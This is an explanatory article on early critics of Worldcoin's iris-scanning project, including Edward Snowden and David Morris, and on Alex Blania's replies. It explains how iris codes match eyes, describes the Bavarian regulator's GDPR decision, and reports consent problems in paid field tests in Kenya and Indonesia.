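# Early critics of Worldcoin, including Edward Snowden, and Alex Blania's replies

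## What Worldcoin proposed in 2021 and who objected

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency and identity project that scans people's irises to check that each person signs up only once. Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, in 2019 with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania. Its scanner, the Orb, is a chrome sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. Someone who passes the scan receives a World ID, a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has not signed up before. Where the law allows, the project also hands out its token, WLD, which the founders' letter from Worldcoin (2023) described as a currency people receive "simply for being human".

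In 2021, Worldcoin's product was the coin, and the eye scan was there to make sure nobody claimed more than one share. The project took the name World in 2024, and Torpey reported in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) that the company now talks less about the coin and more about World ID as a way to prove that someone online is human.

### From the leak to the launch

The public first heard of Worldcoin from Bloomberg Law's *Altman Wants to Scan Your Eyeball in Exchange for Cryptocurrency* (29 June 2021), while the company was still preparing its own announcement. According to the full story, which NDTV reprinted, Altman and Blania agreed to talk only after Bloomberg had uncovered details and asked about them.

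Altman told Bloomberg that he conceived the idea in late 2019 out of an interest in universal basic income, or regular, unconditional payments to everyone. He was the first investor, but said he had no part in day-to-day operations and mainly gave advice when the company needed it. Blania, who was 27 and had studied theoretical physics at Caltech and at Germany's Max Planck Society, ran the company and answered most of the technical questions. Headlines still called the project "Sam Altman's Worldcoin", and critics mostly addressed Altman. Blania remained chief executive in October 2026.

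Blania said fewer than 20 prototype Orbs were in circulation in June 2021, each the size of a basketball and costing about $5,000 to make. The coin did not exist yet, so the company was giving volunteers other cryptocurrency, mostly Bitcoin, for having their eyes scanned. Blania said that the scan would produce a unique numerical code, that the company would then delete the image and never store it, and that users would be able to see how the company used their data.

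Worldcoin made its official announcement on 21 October. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin, Now Valued at $1B, Has Grand Plans* (2021) reported that it had raised $25 million from investors including Coinbase Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. Bloomberg had reported a similar sum in June, but the $1 billion valuation was new. The company had about 70 employees and about 30 Orbs, and had scanned 130,000 people.

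Those people had taken part in what the company called field tests, the period before the July 2023 launch when it scanned people to try out the Orb and train its software. According to Worldcoin's post *How the Launch Works*, twenty-five Orb operators, independent contractors who earned Worldcoin for each person they signed up, were working in twelve countries on four continents. There were about 30 devices, though the post says "more than thirty" in one place and gives a number under 30 in another. An operator in Chile had signed up over 18,000 people in a little over six months, with a staff of twenty working in shifts. One in Indonesia had signed up more than 30,000 in about four months, partly by recruiting a food delivery company's drivers. Of the 130,000 sign-ups, 60,000 came in the four weeks before the post.

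The company extrapolated from this. It planned to make 4,000 Orbs a month, and some of its models projected that more than a billion people would be scanned by 2023. An IEEE Spectrum article reprinted by StatNano (2022) reported that a little over 700,000 had been scanned as of December 2022. Altman and Blania had cautioned in their launch letter, quoted in Product Hunt's *Universal basic crypto*: "Nothing like this has ever been done before and the outcome ..."

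### Why scan eyes at all

A project that gives every person on Earth an equal share of a new currency has to stop people from collecting more than one share. Otherwise, anyone with a phone could open ten accounts, or have a program open ten thousand, and collect a share for each. Computer scientists call this a sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Preventing it requires proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, without necessarily showing who that person is.

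In its post, Worldcoin argued that each of the existing options fell short. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, can show that a human is present, but the same human can solve as many as they like. Government identity documents would work better, but an estimated 1.1 billion people have none, and collecting these documents creates privacy problems. Some projects ask existing members to vouch for new ones, which is hard to do for billions of people. Worldcoin therefore turned to biometrics. It chose the iris over the face, arguing that a selfie does not hold enough information to tell billions of people apart.

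Worldcoin was so particular about this because it had to compare each newcomer with everybody who had ever signed up, and every comparison is another chance for error. A phone that unlocks with a face makes a comparison with only one stored face. Worldcoin's engineers aimed for a false match rate (the chance that the software mistakes two different people for the same person) of one in a million per eye. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the rate for both together is one in a trillion.

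If a billion people signed up, the last would face about a billion comparisons, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match, so their chance of being wrongly rejected would be roughly one in a thousand. Earlier arrivals would face fewer comparisons, and the average over everyone would be half that, which agrees with the 0.05% in the company's post. At that rate, the system would wrongly reject about 500,000 people as already registered. The company also wanted a cheat to need seven thousand attempts, on average, to register a second time.

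For this to work, the company must keep a record of every eye it scans, so that it can tell when someone signs up a second time. It doesn't need to keep the photograph, only something that a later scan of the same eye will match.

That record is the iris code, a string of numbers computed from the iris image, which Worldcoin in 2021 called an IrisHash. It differs from an ordinary cryptographic hash, which turns data into a short string that changes completely if the data changes even slightly. Such a hash couldn't match two photographs of the same eye, because they are never quite identical. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2023) describes iris codes as working like a "fuzzy" hash instead. Software measures the distance between two codes and, if it is small enough, treats them as coming from the same person.

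### A sign-up, step by step

The company's October 2021 post sets out the procedure in two stages, sign-up and claim. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

1. The person's phone creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the phone. The app scrambles the public key and displays it as a QR code.
2. The Orb reads the QR code.
3. The person looks into the Orb, which photographs both irises in infrared light. Other sensors look for tricks such as a photo of an eye or a special contact lens.
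4. The Orb computes the iris code inside the device. It sends the code and the scrambled public key to a server, in a message that it signs with a key of its own.
5. The server checks the signature, to be sure that the message came from a real Orb, and compares the iris code with all the codes in the database. If it finds a match, it rejects the sign-up. If not, it saves the iris code and the public key.
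6. To claim the coins, the app creates a wallet address and sends the server a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The statement here is "I hold the private key to one of the registered public keys". The server learns that this is true and does not learn which key.
7. The server pays the coins into the wallet. A number that comes with the proof, called a nullifier, allows it to refuse a second claim from the same person.

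Worldcoin relied heavily on step 6 when people asked about privacy. Payments on a blockchain are public, so without this step an observer with access to the sign-up records could connect a wallet's entire history to a person's iris code. The proof prevents the company or anyone else from linking the wallet to the iris code. It doesn't affect the iris code itself, which stays in the database alongside the public key that arrived with it.

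In October 2021 the second stage was also largely a plan. The post describes how the company would protect users once the token was live, but at that point people who signed up got only an IOU. In April 2022, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds layer of privacy to biometric cryptocurrency after disapproval* reported that the company had promised to do better at "delinking" the biometric registration from the wallet. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin unveils World ID protocol and SDK* also reported that the company removed those links after the first backlash. The first 130,000 people therefore probably signed up before this protection was working.

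Worldcoin began work on World ID as a product only towards the end of 2021, although it had already promised in its October post that other companies' apps would one day be able to use the proof of personhood. The first critics were therefore mostly responding to a currency that came with an eye scan, and they barely discussed the identity system that World now sells to employers.

The Orb photographs the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. Much of the 2021 coverage, including CoinDesk's launch story, mistakenly says "retina", which is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Some of the critics made the same mistake, but their arguments don't depend on it, since people can't replace either one.

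### The first critics

David Z. Morris, a columnist at the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, was among the first to object. *Gaze Into the Orb to Collect Your Worldcoin* (2021) appeared there on 30 June, the day after Bloomberg's story. Morris liked the aim. He had argued for direct emergency payments early in the pandemic, and he could see the appeal of a system that reached stateless and undocumented people. But he objected to collecting eye scans. People cannot change their eyes, so if the data ever leaks, they can never safely use that form of identification again. He thought it "spectacularly and inherently risky" for a private company to gather such data about everyone. He also asked who would carry the metal balls to remote places, and why people couldn't just open a Bitcoin wallet.

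One of Morris's worries was that Orbs might send raw scans to a central server for conversion into codes, and that thieves could intercept them on the way. According to the October post, the Orb does the conversion itself. Morris had earlier acknowledged that plans might change, since Bloomberg had reported on the company at an early stage. On 25 October, he complained in CoinDesk's *Why Everyone Is Mad at Sam Altman’s Worldcoin* (2021) that the project was going ahead "basically unchanged". He also noted that one of its new investors, Digital Currency Group, was CoinDesk's parent company.

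On launch day Kyle Torpey, a writer on cryptocurrency, asked on Twitter what would stop people from selling their free coins as soon as they got them. If nothing would, he wrote, the fair distribution was "just a game of hot potato". (Torpey reported in October 2026 that WLD was down around 95% from its peak, which fits his worry but doesn't prove it right.) On 23 October 2021 Edward Snowden, who had exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, told the company not to "catalogue eyeballs". The next day Alex Thorn, head of research at the crypto investment firm Galaxy Digital, called Worldcoin "so incredibly dystopian that it’s hard to believe it’s real". ForkLog's *Snowden criticises Worldcoin concept* (2021) reproduces both posts. Thorn gave little argument, but he objected to the worldwide gathering of biometric data and to the "large premine", meaning tokens that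 a project sets aside for insiders before the public can get any.

Many of these critics came from the cryptocurrency world. They did not object to digital money itself, and several made a living from it. Apart from insults and jokes about the Orb, most of what they and the privacy advocates said was about the stored iris code, consent, or centralization.

The complaint about the code is that the company keeps it after deleting the photographs and can use it to match the same eye in future. The company did not hide this. A day before Snowden's post, Quiroz-Gutierrez explained in *Crypto project Worldcoin wants to give you coins* (2021) that the IrisHash goes into a database for comparison with later scans. Yet that month Blania said in Biometric Update's *Worldcoin iris biometrics cryptocurrency project launched by Sam Altman*, "There's no big database of biometric data," which is consistent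 with Quiroz-Gutierrez's account only if an iris code does not count as biometric data.

Morris raised the issue of consent in his first column, writing that the plan looked dangerously similar to "bribing the global poor to compromise their privacy". The field tests gave him some grounds for this, since operators in Kenya, Sudan and Indonesia earned more when they signed up more people. Biometric Update reported that Twitter users also objected to a passage in the privacy policy that seemed to let the company share data with third parties who had "a legitimate purpose for accessing it". The phrase was so vague that people could hardly know what they were agreeing to.

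Worldcoin was centralized in that it asked people to place a great deal of trust in one company, which cryptocurrencies are supposed to make unnecessary. The company designed the Orb, controlled what counted as a valid scan, and kept back a fifth of the tokens for investors and a planned foundation. Blania told CoinDesk that every Orb signs its messages with private keys "so we know it’s actually a real Orb", and that the company therefore had to lock down the whole supply chain. His point about security is sensible, but the arrangement also meant that people could get the free coins only through a device Worldcoin had approved.

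## Snowden's objection to storing iris codes

Snowden made two arguments in his posts of 23 October 2021, which began as a comment on one of Altman's. The narrower one concerns Worldcoin's promise to delete the picture of a person's eye. Snowden replied, in the post that ForkLog reproduces, that "you save the *hashes* produced by the scans", and that those hashes match future scans. If the company can still recognise the eye, deleting the photograph achieves much less than it seems to. A person could accept this argument without objecting to other uses of biometrics, such as unlocking a phone with a fingerprint.

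Snowden told people not to use biometrics against fraud, or for anything else, as Guo and Renaldi (2022) reported for MIT Technology Review, which would rule out iris codes too. His reason, which CoinDesk quoted, was that "the human body is not a ticket-punch". AMBCrypto's *‘Don’t catalogue eyeballs’ is Snowden’s response to Worldcoin* reports that he called the project's privacy techniques "clever and appreciated" but still thought that someone could misuse the biometric data, so better cryptography was unlikely to change his mind.

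### How an iris code matches an eye

The narrow argument depends on the difference between an iris code and the kind of hash that protects passwords. A careful website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. When someone logs in, the website hashes what they typed and checks that the two hashes are identical. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The two strings don't show that the words were almost the same.

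That works for passwords because people can type the same thing every time, but not for eyes, because the pupil may widen, an eyelid may droop, or the person may stand a little further to the left. Worldcoin needed a code that could tolerate such differences.

Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), describes how Worldcoin produced iris codes by adapting the Daugman algorithm, the standard method for iris recognition. A filter turns the image into complex numbers, and the software records only which of four regions each number falls into. It writes the results as a string of ones and zeros, the iris code. To compare two codes, it counts the positions where they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance.

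With codes of only 16 bits, a comparison might look like this:

| Scan | Code | Bits that differ from the stored code |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at sign-up | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | – |
| Same eye, a year later | 1011 0110 1110 0001 | 2 |
| Somebody else's eye | 0010 0111 0100 1101 | 7 |

Suppose the software treats two codes as the same eye if they differ in 4 bits or fewer. It then recognises the returning person and accepts the stranger, whose code differs in 7 bits, as new. A difference of 7 is not unusual, since two unrelated codes will agree on about half their bits by chance.

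A 16-bit code would be too short to use in practice. Two random codes of that length differ in four or fewer places about 4% of the time, so a single comparison would wrongly reject about one newcomer in 26. Real iris codes are far longer, which makes such false matches rare.

Nobody in this example kept a photograph, but the first row of the table is enough to recognise the eye when it is scanned again. Snowden's narrow argument correctly describes the system.

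The iris code may be less dangerous than the picture. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes Cryptography Engineering, went through Worldcoin's documentation and some of its code in August 2023. He found fewer obvious red flags than he expected, and thought the iris code was "hopefully" much less valuable than the raw scan. Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, was more skeptical. In Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, she objected that the company's claim not to store sensitive biometrics holds only if everyone agrees that a code unique to each person isn't sensitive. She also wanted to know what the code might reveal about its owner.

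BayLDA later concluded that someone who stole the codes could, in some cases, reconstruct fragments of the iris image. The fragments might not look much like the original eye, but they could still show signs of disease, such as a melanoma. They might also be good enough to register with another iris-scanning system.

### An eye can't be reset

Morris had already pointed out in June 2021 that people can't change their eyes. If passwords leak, a company can make everyone choose a new one. White observed that there is no "password reset" for iris data, and BayLDA noted that a person cannot "grow" a new eye.

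People can sign up at 18, so BayLDA assumed that their codes would need protection for about 80 years, until roughly 2100. It thought it reasonable to assume that the law could change in that time and give government agencies access to the database. That makes it hard to rely on the good intentions of Tools for Humanity, which was two years old when Snowden posted.

Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at Clarkson University, told Guo and Renaldi about methods that reduce the risk by transforming biometric data before storing it, so that a thief can't recover the original. These methods tend to make matching less accurate. She thought Worldcoin might be doing something like this, but couldn't be sure without seeing its code.

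BayLDA found that from the launch on 24 July 2023 until 14 May 2024, the project stored the iris codes in plain text in a database on Amazon's cloud servers. The foundation that ran the database pointed to its encryption and access restrictions. BayLDA replied that encrypting a database mostly protects the disks and backups. It said that while the system is running, the codes are readable in the server's memory, and an intruder with administrator rights could copy them. BayLDA considered it a basic principle of computer science that nobody should ever store biometric data this way.

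### What Altman and Blania replied

Altman replied to Snowden that Worldcoin was more private than the centralized services people already used, and that anyone could learn only whether someone had signed up. "The hash is cryptographically decoupled from the wallet and all future transactions," he wrote, according to AMBCrypto. He also admitted that he had underestimated people's "visceral reaction" to biometrics, and said the field tests hadn't prepared him for it. Morris wrote in CoinDesk that either Altman had missed the public's turn against invasive technology, which made him unfit to lead the project, or he was pretending to be surprised.

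Blania responded later, in March 2022, telling the journalists Guo and Renaldi that he fully understood the worry but saw it as more of an emotional gut reaction than objective criticism. He said that much of his team came from the cryptocurrency world and cared about privacy, and that critics were overlooking how private the protocol would be once it was finished. He also said privacy experts would scrutinize the system repeatedly before any large-scale release. When he spoke to the journalists, Worldcoin had already scanned 450,000 people and was keeping their images to train its software.

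Snowden's first post made a specific claim about hashes that anyone could check, so "gut reaction" is a poor description of it, though it fits some of the jokes about the Orb. Blania was also defending a system that didn't fully exist yet, and the company had published neither a white paper nor the source code for it. An outside expert who wanted to offer objective criticism in October 2021 had little besides blog posts to work from.

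Blania gave a more substantial answer around the 2023 launch. In Blockworks' *Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet*, he said that the company or anybody else could only ever prove "that you actually are unique or you have signed up before", and that everything else stayed with the user. On the podcast Unchained, he conceded that the project sounded crazy and said "you really need to understand the technology to understand why it's not concerning".

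Green was at first certain that Worldcoin was an excuse to build a valuable biometric database. After he read about the system, his confidence dropped to about 40%. He still wouldn't let an Orb scan his eyes, although he said "I can't quite tell you how it would hurt".

### What the police could learn from a suspect's eye

Suppose a police force obtains the iris codes as the project stored them in 2023, perhaps with a court order. It has a suspect in custody and wants to know what the codes reveal about him.

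To check a suspect against the stored codes, the police first have to produce a code from his eye. The Worldcoin Foundation, which took over responsibility for the data at the launch, told BayLDA that outsiders couldn't do this because they had neither an Orb nor its private algorithm. BayLDA replied that a capable outsider could obtain or build the equipment, and that an approximate copy of the code would be good enough. It thought that a sharp photograph from social media might do. The foundation disputed that, saying that ordinary pictures lack the resolution and the infrared light. It may be right about ordinary pictures, but the police can make a suspect in custody sit in front of a suitable camera. They could also order the foundation to do the comparison.

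If the code matches, the police learn that the suspect signed up, and they also get whatever the company stored with his code. According to Green, that included the public part of his World ID credential and possibly a phone number or email address, if he had given one.

The match doesn't reveal his payments to them, because the zero-knowledge proof keeps those separate from his iris code. Green thought this part of the design was well thought-out, but he listed some ways it could fail. If a new credential and a claim appear on the blockchain within minutes of each other, it isn't hard to guess that they belong together, and server logs could reveal more.

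The suspect's phone would be a bigger problem for him, since it holds his private key, and police who can unlock it don't need the iris code. Worldcoin warned that losing control of the key could expose even a user's past actions.

Without a suspect, the codes are much less informative, because they don't come with names. That changes if a government already has a database of its citizens' irises. BayLDA considered this possibility too, and thought codes from different systems could be comparable even if the software that produced them wasn't identical.

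Blania's answer holds up fairly well against the fear, reasonable in 2021, that Worldcoin would connect people's bodies to their spending. But Snowden's narrow argument was that the stored code would match a future scan. Such a match shows that the person has signed up before. Blania and Altman both conceded the point and presented it as reassurance.

How much that matters depends on what signing up means. In 2021, it meant that someone had wanted some free cryptocurrency, which hardly needs to stay secret for 80 years. But the same code can be put to new uses without another scan. In a video call, Worldcoin told BayLDA that a World ID could stop someone banned from an online service from returning under a new account. Green pointed to a passage in the company's white paper about using biometrics to recover lost accounts. He warned that the risk to users would be much greater if an iris could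 unlock money. He saw no sign in 2023 that the system worked that way, but nothing prevented the company from changing it.

### "The only solution we found"

None of this answers the broad argument that people shouldn't use biometrics at all. Blania's reply is essentially that there was no other way. "We didn't want to build a biometric device, even," he said in an interview quoted in MetaFilter's *Do Not Taunt Happy Fun Orb* (2022). "It's just the only solution we found."

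The argument starts from scale. Blania told Blockworks that telling billions of people apart was "a really, really hard problem" because error rates become too high. In its report on an interview with him, CNN gave the company's position that only the iris is distinctive enough to identify everyone on the planet. The need for such a system also grows as AI improves. Blania and Altman both said at a conference covered by IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, that the technology would become critical as more people have to show that they are human online.

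This is a persuasive argument for using irises rather than faces, and the arithmetic about false matches supports it. But it supports cataloguing irises at all only if the goal is a single system that covers the whole world, which Snowden didn't want. He thought that people needed a way to pay each other without middlemen, and he didn't think that giving everyone a fair share of a new coin justified cataloguing their irises.

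The AI version of the argument is stronger, since fake accounts trouble people who have no interest in cryptocurrency. But it applies to fewer cases than Blania suggested. White distinguishes between checking that a user is human and checking that the user is a *unique* human, with only one account. A website that wants to keep out bots may only need to know that its users are human. Uniqueness matters for a vote, a ban or a handout, and only a check for uniqueness requires a comparison with everyone who has ever signed up. Even then, a vote among ten thousand people doesn't need a method that works for eight billion.

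An iris scan may be the best available way to stop one person from opening a thousand accounts, but it doesn't stop that person from buying accounts other people opened. The scan shows only that one person was present when the account was created. Green noted that the later proofs use only the keys on the phone, so someone can have their eyes scanned and then sell the account. White reported that people in Cambodia and Nigeria were already selling theirs.

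### Splitting the codes

In 2024, Worldcoin began sending iris images to the user's own phone instead of keeping copies for users who agreed to it. This didn't address Snowden's objection, which already assumed the images would be deleted. A second change, in May 2024, was more relevant to his argument. The project began splitting each iris code into two pieces and giving them to different companies. The method, secure multiparty computation, lets several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the data.

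In a simplified version, the system hides the number 1 by picking a random number, say 58, and giving 58 to one company and −57 to the other. Neither company can learn anything from its number alone, but the two numbers add up to 1. If the system splits every bit of an iris code this way, each company holds a list of random-looking numbers. If both companies know the newcomer's code, each can calculate a partial distance from its own list, and the two partial distances add up to the real one.

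BayLDA describes the first version of the system:

1. The Orb computes the newcomer's iris code and sends it, still whole, to the servers.
2. Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary calculates a partial distance for every piece it holds, and passes the code on to Worldcoin Europe, a subsidiary of the foundation.
3. Worldcoin Europe does the same with its own pieces and sends back the results.
4. Tools for Humanity adds up the partial distances to see whether any stored code is close enough to be a match.
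5. If none is, the system splits the new code, and each company stores one piece.

A thief who steals only one company's database now gets nothing useful. This is an improvement, but a limited one, because both companies stored their pieces of the codes on Amazon's cloud and took instructions from the foundation. The foundation said its contracts ruled out recombining the pieces. BayLDA replied that the foundation could change its instructions at any time, but that its assessment might be different if a truly independent party held one of the pieces. Worldcoin described this version as temporary and said it might later divide the codes among three parties.

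The police in the earlier example would have a harder time stealing the codes, but they would get the same answer as before if they could make the companies run the suspect's eye through the usual sign-up check. The system was designed to find matches without reassembling the codes.

### The Bavarian decision

BayLDA handled the case for all of Europe because the project's European subsidiary was in Bavaria. It opened its investigation in April 2023 and issued its decision in December 2024. Much of the dispute was about whether an iris code identifies anyone.

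The foundation said no, arguing that it didn't know its users' names and only sorted people into "new human user" and "existing human user". It also maintained that the codes weren't personal data, and that the split pieces certainly weren't. Blania had made a similar claim in 2021, when he denied that there was a big database of biometric data.

BayLDA rejected all of it. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, identifying someone means being able to distinguish them from everybody else, even without knowing their name. BayLDA used an example from European guidelines in which a shop uses face recognition to show returning customers targeted advertisements. The shop can tell the customers apart without knowing who they are. Worldcoin did the same with irises every time somebody signed up, and continued to after splitting the codes. BayLDA's legal reasoning is very close to Snowden's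 narrow argument.

In 2023, the app listed the iris code among the user's data but marked it as something the user couldn't delete. Worldcoin's reason was that anyone who erased their code could sign up again to collect a second payment or get around a ban. However, it offered deletion from 2 April to 8 May 2024. Then it introduced the split codes, declared that the iris codes no longer existed, and said it had no duty to delete the pieces.

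To limit each person to one account, the company had to keep a record of everyone who signed up. The foundation told BayLDA that letting people erase their codes had already required a significant sacrifice, and that having to rely on consent would defeat the system's purpose. BayLDA nevertheless put the right to erasure first. The app asked users to consent to the comparison at sign-up, but the foundation relied on its own "legitimate interest" to keep the code afterwards and check future users against it. BayLDA held that this required explicit consent as well.

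BayLDA reprimanded the foundation for storing the codes in plain text and ordered it to erase the European codes and pieces collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024. The foundation would have one month to give users a way to delete their data and two months to obtain proper consent, and would face a €50,000 penalty for each of these orders it failed to carry out. BayLDA postponed deciding whether the split system was secure enough. World could continue scanning irises in Europe if people explicitly consented and could later withdraw consent, so BayLDA did not adopt Snowden's broad argument.

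In *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024), BayLDA president Michael Will said that everyone who had given the project their iris data would be able to have it erased. But the deadlines for carrying out BayLDA's orders start only once the decision is final, and Euronews (2024) reported that World had appealed. World doesn't have to comply unless the decision survives that appeal.

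## Whether people who were paid for a scan gave real consent

Long before the Bavarian regulator insisted on explicit consent, critics questioned whether the people in Worldcoin's field tests had really consented. Because a stranger had promised them about $20, some participants had ticked a box in an app to accept terms they couldn't read.

European and Kenyan law use much the same tests for valid consent. It has to be:

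- informed, meaning that people know what the company collects and why
- specific, so that agreeing to a check for duplicate accounts doesn't also cover, say, training software
- free, meaning that people can say no without undue pressure
- revocable, meaning that people can change their minds later and have the company stop using their data

Most of the evidence comes from two investigations published a day apart in April 2022. Richard Nieva and Aman Sethi of BuzzFeed News interviewed eight current and former Orb operators and obtained confidential presentations, operator contracts and more than 100 screenshots of discussions between operators and Worldcoin executives. For MIT Technology Review, Guo and Renaldi interviewed more than 35 people in Indonesia, Kenya, Sudan, Ghana, Chile and Norway, including operators and people they had scanned. They also watched a sign-up event in Indonesia.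 Guo and Renaldi concluded that Worldcoin's representatives had used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company admitted, and failed to get meaningful informed consent.

Neither investigation used a random sample, and unhappy people may be more eager to talk to reporters. But people interviewed in different countries described similar problems, and the internal documents help explain them.

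### What people knew

In December 2021, Iyus Ruswandi's mother woke him early to go to a "social assistance giveaway" at an Islamic school in the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh. Village officials were handing out queue numbers. Ruswandi asked a Worldcoin representative which charity this was, and the representative said only that they were giving away money.

The principal of a school that hosted one of these events told Guo and Renaldi that many people thought the government was running it. He said a local official had paid 2,000 rupiah, about 14 US cents, for each person scanned. The money came from a company co-founded by Worldcoin's top Indonesian operator. Worldcoin said it hadn't known about the payments, called them an isolated incident, and suggested that most or all of them might be ordinary operating costs.

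Worldcoin offered a 45-minute workshop on cryptocurrency at an Islamic high school in West Java. The staff spent the time setting up apps and email accounts and scanning about a dozen students, which left no time to explain cryptocurrency or how to give or withdraw consent. At least one student was 15, too young under Worldcoin's terms.

Worldcoin's terms, privacy policy and data consent form were in English. Elias Okwara of Access Now, a digital rights group, told BuzzFeed News that informed consent means being "in a position to fully understand what is going on", and pointed out that most Kenyans speak Kiswahili. Ángel Rodriguez, a metro security guard in Chile, accepted the terms without knowing English. Worldcoin told Guo and Renaldi that its app had no link to the data consent form until late 2021, at least a year after field tests began.

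Worldcoin said it would soon publish the privacy form in six languages. In the meantime, it said, operators were explaining everything, and "their whole purpose and role is to explain to people what they consent ...". Yet in its terms, as quoted by Brave New Coin, the company says it has "no control over" operators and disclaims "all liability for what they say". Worldcoin can't reasonably rely on operators to obtain consent and also refuse responsibility for how they do it.

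Many operators couldn't explain much. Bryan Mtembei, an operator in Kenya who had recently graduated in engineering, had hoped for training but was told only to bring in more people and earn more money. He estimated that 40% of the people he approached were worried about sharing their biometric data. When he had raised similar worries himself, a representative assured him that Worldcoin's white paper addressed them, but there was no white paper.

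Operators also had reason to hurry. According to BuzzFeed News, they normally earned $3 per sign-up, and $6 for each one above their target. The target was typically about 500 a week, and an operator who missed 500 two weeks in a row had to give up the Orb. An operator working alone who spent ten minutes explaining the form to each of 500 people would need 83 hours a week. Worldcoin's marketing guidelines forbade operators to call the coin a "great investment", but one operator said a representative had advised, "Just tell people it's free money."

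Blania admitted to BuzzFeed News that in some places communication and marketing "could have been clearer and better", and promised to improve them. He told Guo and Renaldi that "you looked at the testing operation of a Series A company", a start-up at an early stage of raising money. Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin's First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects* argued that a company planning to reach a billion people in a year can't use that excuse.

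Blania's answer is more convincing for some failures than for others. A small company testing new hardware will have Orbs that overheat and may pay some bonuses late. But translating a consent form is cheap, and Guo and Renaldi reported that a recent $100 million funding round had valued Worldcoin at $3 billion.

### The photographs

In October 2021, CoinDesk reported Blania's assurance that photos of users' eyes "are not stored anywhere". When he spoke to CoinDesk, 130,000 people had already signed up. Yet by March 2022 Worldcoin was keeping images of roughly 450,000 people, who must have included most of those 130,000.

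The wording on the company's website was more careful. VICE's *Eye-Scanning Silver Orb Cryptocurrency Launches With $1 Billion Valuation* quotes it as saying that the original image "will not need to be stored or uploaded", which can be read as a promise about the finished system. In a blog post, Worldcoin disclosed that it collected and stored more data during field tests than it would afterwards. It promised to delete all the biometric data from the tests once the algorithms were good enough, but gave no date.

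So Blania may have been describing the design he was working towards, but his statement was wrong about what happened to people who looked into an Orb that month.

The consent form said that the Orb took high-resolution images of the user's body, face and eyes, mapped the face in 3D and measured body temperature. It also mentioned using radar to detect heartbeat and breathing, which Worldcoin told Guo and Renaldi it had never done. The company would use the data for "purposes such as training of our neural network", so anyone who signed was agreeing to an open-ended list of uses. The form also warned that Worldcoin's procedures might not meet the requirements of the GDPR. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told Guo and Renaldi that the law allows no such exceptions.

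Anastasia Golovina, a Worldcoin spokesperson, said that everyone in the field tests was fully informed about the data and agreed before signing up. But nobody Guo and Renaldi interviewed remembered an operator explaining that they were test users, or that Worldcoin would use their images for training. Worldcoin was much more explicit with the operators, whose contract said, "You should think of yourself as a product tester."

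By 2023, Worldcoin's consent form let people have the scan while opting out of image storage, according to Blockworks' *Worldcoin to continue working with regulators after international controversy*. Tools for Humanity now collects training data in separate campaigns with their own privacy notice, and lets participants delete all the data they contribute. It could have offered these choices in 2021, though it would probably have found fewer volunteers.

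In the field tests, withdrawing consent was harder than giving it. The consent form let people withdraw, and Golovina said the company would then delete their data. But BuzzFeed News couldn't establish how Worldcoin would find one person's images if it had anonymized them all, and the people Guo and Renaldi interviewed didn't know they could ask for deletion. Deleting the images would still have left the iris code, which users couldn't erase until April 2024.

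### Twenty dollars in Kenya and in Norway

Some critics objected to the payment itself. Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told BuzzFeed News that paying people for their biometrics was "very problematic to privacy and to equity". On the day of the launch, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) issued a statement accusing Worldcoin of "bribing the poorest and most vulnerable people" to hand over their biometrics.

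Other critics were more concerned about where Worldcoin recruited people. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, said the company was taking advantage of "vulnerable people" and should have studied local conditions long before considering any deployment. Pete Howson of Northumbria University called the field tests a form of crypto-colonialism, in which companies try out blockchain projects on communities that can't fight back. He thought decentralization made this worse because nobody is clearly liable when something goes wrong.

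Blania told BuzzFeed News that the idea that Worldcoin existed to harvest eyeballs in return for a possibly worthless coin was "just very wrong". He again said that there was no other way to give everyone a fair share. He may well have believed this, but it explains Worldcoin's motives, and a well-meaning company can still put pressure on people who need money.

Worldcoin operated in both Kenya and Norway, and at first it generally offered people about $20 in its token. In 2021, economic output per person was roughly $2,000 in Kenya and $90,000 in Norway. By that measure, $20 was nearly four days' income in Kenya and about two hours' income in Norway. Worldcoin would have had to offer Norwegians about $900 each to tempt them as much, and quite a few would probably have accepted.

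This doesn't prove that the Kenyan was exploited. If $20 matters more to her, she also gains more from the deal. Worldcoin could have made the temptation equal by offering Kenyans 44 cents, but few people would call that fairer. (Guo and Renaldi wrote that the promise of less than half a dollar was enough in Kenya, but that seems to be what a recruiter such as Mtembei earned per scan.) A rule against paying poor people any sum that matters to them would also prohibit most jobs.

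The payment is harder to defend given what people didn't know. Someone who understands that a company will keep pictures of her face and body, and who would rather have the money, has made a choice that others should respect. She hasn't made that choice if she thinks she is collecting government aid, and the more she needs the money, the less likely she is to leave when nobody can answer her questions. Willis Okach, a Nairobi student who was scanned and then recruited others, thought Worldcoin had approached students because they didn't have much money.

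It was unclear what people were getting for a scan. After Worldcoin stopped offering Bitcoin in autumn 2021, they got only the IOU. BuzzFeed News described a 32-year-old truck driver named Kudzanayi who accepted a $20 voucher after a recruiter boasted that its value would rise 500%. Months later, he mistook a reporter's text message for one from Worldcoin and replied, "You are thieves." Worldcoin had warned in its contract for operators that it might never issue the token.

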